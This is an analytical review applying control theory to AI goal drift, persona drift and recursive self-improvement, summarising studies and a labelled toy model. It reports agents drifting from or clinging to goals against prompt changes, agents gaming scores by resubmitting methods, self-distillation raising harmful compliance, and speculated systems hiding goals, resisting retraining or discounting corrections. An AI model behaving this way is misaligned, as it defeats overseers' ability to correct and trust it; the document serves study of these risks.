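*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues the opposite, that correction can slow drift but not reverse it while the old conversation remains in the context. GPT-5.1 is a counterexample. After taking over a fund with a long history of bad trades, it brought the drift score back to zero with the whole history still in its context.

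### One stable pattern or two?

Under the same instructions, Qwen3-235B kept to its goal when it ran the fund from the start but drifted further when it inherited one that was already drifting. That could mean the agent has two stable patterns of behaviour, and its history determines which one it follows.

Copying could produce this effect. Let m be the share of past decisions in the context that served the wrong goal, and suppose the share among the agent's next decisions is

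m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

If 20% of the agent's past decisions were wrong, 6% of its next ones will be, so the drift corrects itself. If 80% were wrong, 94% of the next ones will be, so the drift grows. The agent has two stable patterns, all right and all wrong, with a tipping point at 50% wrong. A straight-line fit like that of Dongre and colleagues cannot show both patterns, because a sloping line crosses zero only once and so has only one equilibrium.

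The inherited drift has other possible explanations. The agents might have been recovering, but too slowly to finish in ten steps. They inherited a portfolio of the wrong stocks along with the history. The simulation also sends agents approving messages once they start to favour the wrong goal. This is *positive feedback*, in which the response to a departure increases the departure. It could create a second stable pattern even if the model never copied anything.

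An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same instructions and portfolio but different histories, with anywhere from 0% to 100% of past decisions wrong. Each run would last hundreds of steps and include no praise. If there is only one stable pattern, all the runs should eventually behave alike, but if there are two, the runs should split into two groups according to how bad the starting history was. Researchers could then insert bad decisions into a good run. A few should affect the agent's behaviour only temporarily, while a larger number should change it permanently, even after those decisions have dropped out of its context.

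One result from Menon and colleagues suggests two patterns of behaviour. They had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Nearly every run then followed one goal perfectly rather than compromising between the two. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. But no run shows an agent switching from one pattern to the other because of a temporary disturbance, which would be the clearest evidence that there are two patterns.

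### Holding a persona in place

A model can also drift in character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded three models' average activations as they played up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a reviewer, and as they answered normally. Subtracting the role average from the normal average gives a direction in the model's activations, and a reply's position along it shows how much the model is behaving like its usual assistant.

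The models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing. They moved away from it when simulated users discussed emotional problems or asked the model about its own nature. Models that had moved further away were more likely to answer a harmful question, but distance wasn't the only factor. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

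The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on that message than on the model's previous position. If so, much of this drift is the model following its input, and it should end when the user changes to a routine task, such as help with a spreadsheet. But they acknowledge that the latest message also reflects the conversation so far, so a better test would send the same message after different conversations.

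In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 23 models. They copied a real coding session of 9,643 agent steps at 12 points and asked each copy a few unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. Models that normally say they have no preferences often named a favourite after the real session. 17 of the 23 models lost at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like their answers were.

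History does matter, but the change in the assistant's manner was often present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily. Replacing the history with a summary, as coding agents do when their context fills up, didn't reliably remove the change. Inserting one short exchange that restated the assistant's role restored its usual manner in nearly all the models tested, though control tests suggested that other interruptions might work too. These results don't show that the agents had drifted from their task. The long history improved their tool calls, probably because it contained useful information about the work.

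Lu and colleagues propose a correction inside the network, which they call *activation capping*. If v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, h is the current activation and τ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the limit is 5 and the activation is at 3, the method moves it 2 units towards the assistant. If the activation is at 6, the method leaves it unchanged. This correction is feedback because it depends on a measurement of the current text, unlike the steering vectors of Nguyen and colleagues, which are the same for every prompt. The method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that try to make a model misbehave by giving it a character to play, without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability. For drift over long conversations, the evidence is a few case studies.

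The cap keeps the model's manner within a range but doesn't keep the model on its goal, so an agent could buy the wrong stocks while still sounding like an assistant. The cap might also interfere when a novelist asks for an unusual voice, since Lu and colleagues found that such requests move a model away from its usual persona.

### Resisting drift and accepting correction

Menon and colleagues warn that drift-resistant agents may also lack *corrigibility*, the willingness to let the right people correct them. A good controller should follow a new set point and resist disturbances, but an agent receives both its owner's new instructions and a stranger's arguments as text.

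The usual test of goal drift doesn't distinguish following a goal from repeating past actions. An agent that just repeated its first few trades would get a perfect score over 30 steps of pressure. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed that test, but it also kept acting the same way when the system prompt changed. GPT-5.1 recovered from inherited drift and adopted the new goal immediately, so an agent can do both. Gemini 2.5 Flash also adopted the new goal but was vulnerable to inherited drift.

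Whether a change in behavior counts as drift also depends on who has the authority to change the goal. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the system prompt, while both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user. Either response could be right, depending on whether the user owns the fund. In the rewriting task, a user who asks for an anecdote may have changed their mind, yet the experiment treats compliance as drift. On the other hand, anyone able to add a false security warning to the code could exploit the coding agents that broke rules for the sake of security.

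Sometimes the original goal is the problem. In the emergency room simulation, a critical patient has a 20% chance of dying at each step, so one who waits three steps has about a 51% chance of surviving. An agent gets a perfect score by putting insured patients with minor complaints first. Many people would want the agent to object, and most would want a doctor to be able to overrule it.

A better test could send the agent the same request to change its goal from someone authorized to change it and from someone who isn't, then check that the agent accepts the first request and refuses the second.

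## Can repeated correction keep successive AI systems on their intended goals?

Developers also correct AI systems across generations by testing each model and training its successor differently. As AI systems take over more of this work, the process approaches *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system builds a better one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although these figures rely on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

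A small flaw in one system's goals could grow as each system shapes the next. In control terms, the environment is AI development, and the controlled variable is the distance between a system's goals and the intended ones.

### Steering instead of aiming

Some alignment researchers argue that the first AI system needs only to start close enough to the intended goals for developers to keep its successors on course. Similarly, a spacecraft can reach Mars after an imperfect launch because it measures its position and corrects its course along the way. The first system would need exactly the right goals if nobody could correct the later ones, but these researchers object that this assumption treats self-improvement as an open loop.

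In this feedback loop, the sensors are behavioural tests and tools that read a model's internal activity. The actuators are further training and direct changes to the model, such as activation steering. The actuators needn't be precise, but developers have to know roughly in which direction each one changes the model's behaviour. Delay is a danger in any loop, since a room, for example, keeps cooling while the heating controller calculates. But AI developers may be able to stop after each generation, test the model and correct it before it builds anything.

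An older argument for continuing correction starts from human values. A fixed objective would have to specify what people want in every future situation, including ones that nobody has imagined. If people keep telling the system what they want, its objective can change along with their circumstances. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) similarly define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and add that whoever is in control must be able to reset those goals later.

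Keeping AI systems on their intended goals is harder than keeping a spacecraft on course in one respect, because navigators know where Mars is, while people often don't know what they will want in an unfamiliar situation. A system that helps them decide may also influence what they choose.

### How much correction is enough?

The following equation is a made-up illustration rather than a published result. Let m be a system's misalignment, measured on some numerical scale:

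m(next) = a(m − c(m − b)) + e

Misalignment, m, grows by a factor a from one generation to the next. The developers' tests miss an amount b, so the developers measure m − b and remove a fraction c of that. Building the new system also adds new misalignment, e.

With a = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the equation becomes m(next) = 0.75m + 0.75b + e, and misalignment settles at 3b + 4e. If the tests miss nothing (b = 0) and e = 1, misalignment approaches 4 whether the first system starts at 0 or at 10. After ten generations, the gap between those two cases shrinks from 10 to about 0.6. Without correction, it would grow to about 580. So if correction is strong enough, the first system doesn't need to be exactly right.

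If developers remove only 30% of the misalignment they measure, each departure is multiplied by 1.05 per generation, and misalignment grows without limit. The loop is stable only if a(1 − c) is less than 1, which here means developers must remove more than a third of the misalignment they measure. The table shows other cases, with b and e equal to 1.

| What developers remove | Multiplier for a departure | Where misalignment settles |
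|---|---|---|
| 30% of what they measure | 1.05 | It keeps growing |
| 50% | 0.75 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 50%, but only in every second generation | 1.125 per two generations | It keeps growing |

Removing everything the tests detect still leaves a misalignment of 2.5. An integral term, like the one in the heated room example, could lower it to 1. The tests would then read zero, so the developers would have no reason to make further corrections.

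In the equation, the tests miss a fixed amount of misalignment. If they instead detect 60% of it, whatever its size, removing half of what they detect removes only 30% of the total, and the loop diverges. Missing a fixed share is therefore worse than missing a fixed amount, because it can make the loop unstable.

Strong correction can also fail if it comes late. Suppose developers use each system's predecessor's test results to correct for 80% of the misalignment those results show. Successive systems then swing to either side of the resting point, and the swings grow by about 10% per generation. In practice, models might comply too readily, then refuse too much, then comply too readily again. Chin and colleagues include lagging indicators and badly timed interventions among the ways control loops fail.

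Nobody has measured a, b, c or e for real AI development, and a single number can't describe a system's goals. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists formal convergence criteria for recursive self-modification as an open problem.

### What the tests miss

The most serious objection to the feedback argument is that no sensor measures alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which copies of one AI agent work with human researchers to align its successor. Before each release, the copies and researchers estimate the probability that the successor is secretly pursuing an objective of its own. It is too dangerous to test this directly by giving the successor a chance to do serious harm and watching what it does, so researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in artificial tests, and judge how much those reveal.

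Adding more tests may help less than expected. Suppose ten tests each miss a certain fault 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all the tests share a mistaken assumption that hides the fault, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to be more common when AI agents do the research, because copies of a model have the same weights and training data. They also expect the remaining errors to be harder to spot, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others.

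*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that undetected misbehaviour accumulates across the loop, so a good safety evaluation result can't certify that the whole system is safe. Likewise, in the illustration at c = 0.5, a blind spot of b adds 3b to the final misalignment because each generation amplifies what the tests missed in the one before.

A sensor can also get worse over time. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A change like that could increase b even if the developers kept all their old tests.

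Optimisation can also exploit a faulty measurement, raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. This is called *reward hacking*. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) explains that it can happen even when a model's weights are fixed, because the model adapts its outputs to feedback over several turns. By 2024, researchers were calling this *in-context reward hacking*. Suppose an agent rewrites an advertisement every day and keeps whichever version gets more clicks. If exaggeration attracts clicks, the advertisement becomes less truthful each time, and this happens faster when the loop is more effective.

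*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger example. AI agents at Anthropic proposed ways to train misbehaviour out of other models, saw how each method scored, and tried again. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten identical submissions will score about 3 points too high on average.

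Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, so the safeguards mostly worked. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

Training a model on a measure of alignment is itself a feedback loop, so control theory applies even when the measure is accurate. In the illustration, correction that is too weak, too late or too infrequent fails even if the tests miss nothing. Some critics conclude that control theory has little to offer here, because developers with an accurate measure could train models directly on it, and without one a controller will only pursue the wrong target. They are right that better control can't remove a constant bias in the measurement.

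### When each model changes the next one's data

Mathematicians have studied a related loop in which a model changes the data used to train its successor. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

Suppose an app forecasts how long a route will take, and drivers avoid the route when the forecast is long. If the app forecasts θ minutes, the journey takes 45 − 0.5θ minutes. Each week, the developers retrain the app to forecast the previous week's average journey time. If the first forecast is 40 minutes, the next three are 25, 32.5 and 28.75, and the forecasts settle at 30, where they are correct. If drivers react twice as strongly, the journey takes 45 − θ minutes, and the forecasts alternate between 40 and 5 forever. *Performative Prediction* also includes an example that alternates between 1 and 0.

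*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. γ describes how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. In the forecasting example, γ/β is 1, while ε is 0.5 for the calmer drivers and 1 for the others. So the condition works like a limit on gain, since retraining settles only if the data don't shift too much when the model changes.

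The theorem requires a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses without that shape, under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. That makes the theory more relevant to AI development, but developers would still have to show that the assumption holds for their data.

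Convergence is also little evidence that the result is good. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss on the data it produces. Even a model with low loss may not do what people want. For example, if users grew used to flattery and rated it highly, a chatbot trained on their ratings could settle into flattering them, and further retraining would not change this.

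Language models can also produce their own training data. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied *self-distillation*, which trains a model to respond to a prompt as it would if the prompt included some extra text. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round. The researchers used 20 harmful requests, which the original models refused or answered safely, and the extra text was harmless, such as the word "Excellent".

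After repeated rounds, the models complied with many harmful requests that weren't in the training set. On a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. Compliance did not rise like this when the extra text was "Do not help with my request". Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the harmless text slightly changes how an answer begins, and that each round amplifies the change. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated more.

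This is good evidence that misalignment can grow from round to round without harmful answers in the initial data. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported each model's results from the stage of training where it scored as most harmful on a validation set, so 97% is a peak rather than an equilibrium. With enough further rounds, the models produce nonsense. Specially selected harmless requests caused the problem, but randomly chosen ones didn't.

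The experiment also had no corrective loop to test the model after each round and train it back towards refusing, though compliance with harmful requests is one of the easier failures to measure. In the illustration's terms, the experiment suggests that *a* can exceed 1, but it doesn't show that correction would fail.

### Is correction fast enough?

The experiment at Anthropic gives the best evidence so far on how quickly AI agents can find corrections. Chen and colleagues chose ten known failures, including deception and *sycophancy* (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents tested each method by training a small model for about 30 minutes and could read one another's results. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had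 never seen.

The agents worked with three to five benchmarks for each failure. When they optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This supports using several different sensors, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours designing a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the humans submitted their designs without seeing any results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. The difference may therefore reflect the value of feedback as much as the relative skill of humans and AI.

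Chen and colleagues score a method by how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score it closes. This score is close to c in the illustration, the fraction of measured misalignment that developers remove. In two of the sycophancy experiments, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Correction that strong could contain misalignment if it grew by a factor of less than about 1.3 or 1.4 per generation, respectively. Nobody knows the real growth factor, so it is unclear whether this would be enough, though longer training might close more of the gap.

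Chen and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could correct a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is encouraging for the feedback argument, because each system in a chain would have to help correct a stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 optimised its data against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the result doesn't show how much the audit missed. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If the improvements didn't last, each generation would have to repeat the work.

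Researchers may not be able to correct harder failures as quickly as known ones. Some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers couldn't test hundreds of corrections in a weekend. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the illustration, correcting only every second generation made a stable loop diverge.

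In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift over repeated cycles of improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles, and a drift score levelled off after three to five cycles. This is weak evidence of stability, partly because the procedure stopped a run whenever its drift score crossed a limit. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. Because the model was improving its answers rather than building a successor, the experiment provides little evidence about drift between generations.

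### Jumps and resistance

The illustration also assumes that misalignment changes smoothly and that correction always works, but both assumptions may be false for a capable system. For example, correction might stop working once misalignment passes 20, because the system then hides its goals or prevents retraining. With b = 0, e = 1 and c = 0.5, a system at 8 would have better-aligned successors. But if a new training method suddenly tripled its misalignment to 24, correction would stop working, and misalignment would then grow by more than half in every generation.

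Feedback therefore widens the range of acceptable goals for the first system, but the range still has limits, and every later system has to stay within them. Some pessimists think that AI systems already have the wrong goals and accept correction only because they are too weak to gain by resisting it. If so, correction could keep succeeding in tests until a system became strong enough to resist.

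A system could also become harder to correct without intending to resist. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) considers systems that can change how they learn. Such a system might learn from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually give corrections less weight because they interfere with its rewards. It could still pass every familiar test. In the illustration, if c started at 0.5 and fell by 5% per generation, after eight generations it would be too low to keep the loop stable.

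Wang and colleagues propose that developers test correctability directly, by giving a system a limited correction and checking whether its behaviour also changes in related cases that the correction didn't cover. This test seems worth doing because it would measure c rather than m. The proposal is based on theory and a small synthetic study, and they do not claim to have validated their account of these failures on deployed systems.

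Bowkis and colleagues describe another way AI development may differ from spaceflight. In most fields, researchers can correct mistakes when later results expose them. But if a safety assessment of an AI system is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The feedback argument works only if mistakes are small enough to survive, which is more plausible if each system is only slightly more capable than the last and developers test it before giving it access to anything important.

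Who does the correcting also matters. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) expects that people may be unable to stay involved if the process moves too fast or the decisions become too complicated. AI systems could take over the alignment research, but Conitzer calls relying on this a "Hail Mary". Once people stop intervening, the first AI system and its automated correctors form one combined system that is either aligned or not, so the original problem of getting the starting point right returns.

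One reply is that a controller can be much simpler than its environment, as a thermostat is simpler than a house. People might therefore supervise systems they don't fully understand. But a thermostat has a reliable thermometer, and a house can't manipulate the reading as an AI system might. Conitzer's objection is strong against full automation and weaker if people keep checking results they can still understand.

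*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (Worley, 2024) uses control theory to argue that governments should restrict closed-loop AI, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. An open-loop system can't improve itself, so a person has to improve it and can judge the result. Worley admits that the boundary between open-loop and closed-loop systems is hard to enforce. A language model with fixed weights can still adapt through its memory, and someone can connect two open-loop systems to make a closed one.

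The two positions are compatible because they concern different loops. Worley wants to limit the loop in which an AI system improves itself, while the argument for feedback concerns the loop in which people correct the system. Limiting self-improvement would give people more time to make corrections.

Pausing after each generation would have the same effect, but competition discourages developers from pausing. Conitzer reports that some people see this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each developer gains by going ahead even though all would be better off if none did. Others at the same meeting disputed that description. Even if they are right, a developer who fears falling behind has a reason to test less often.
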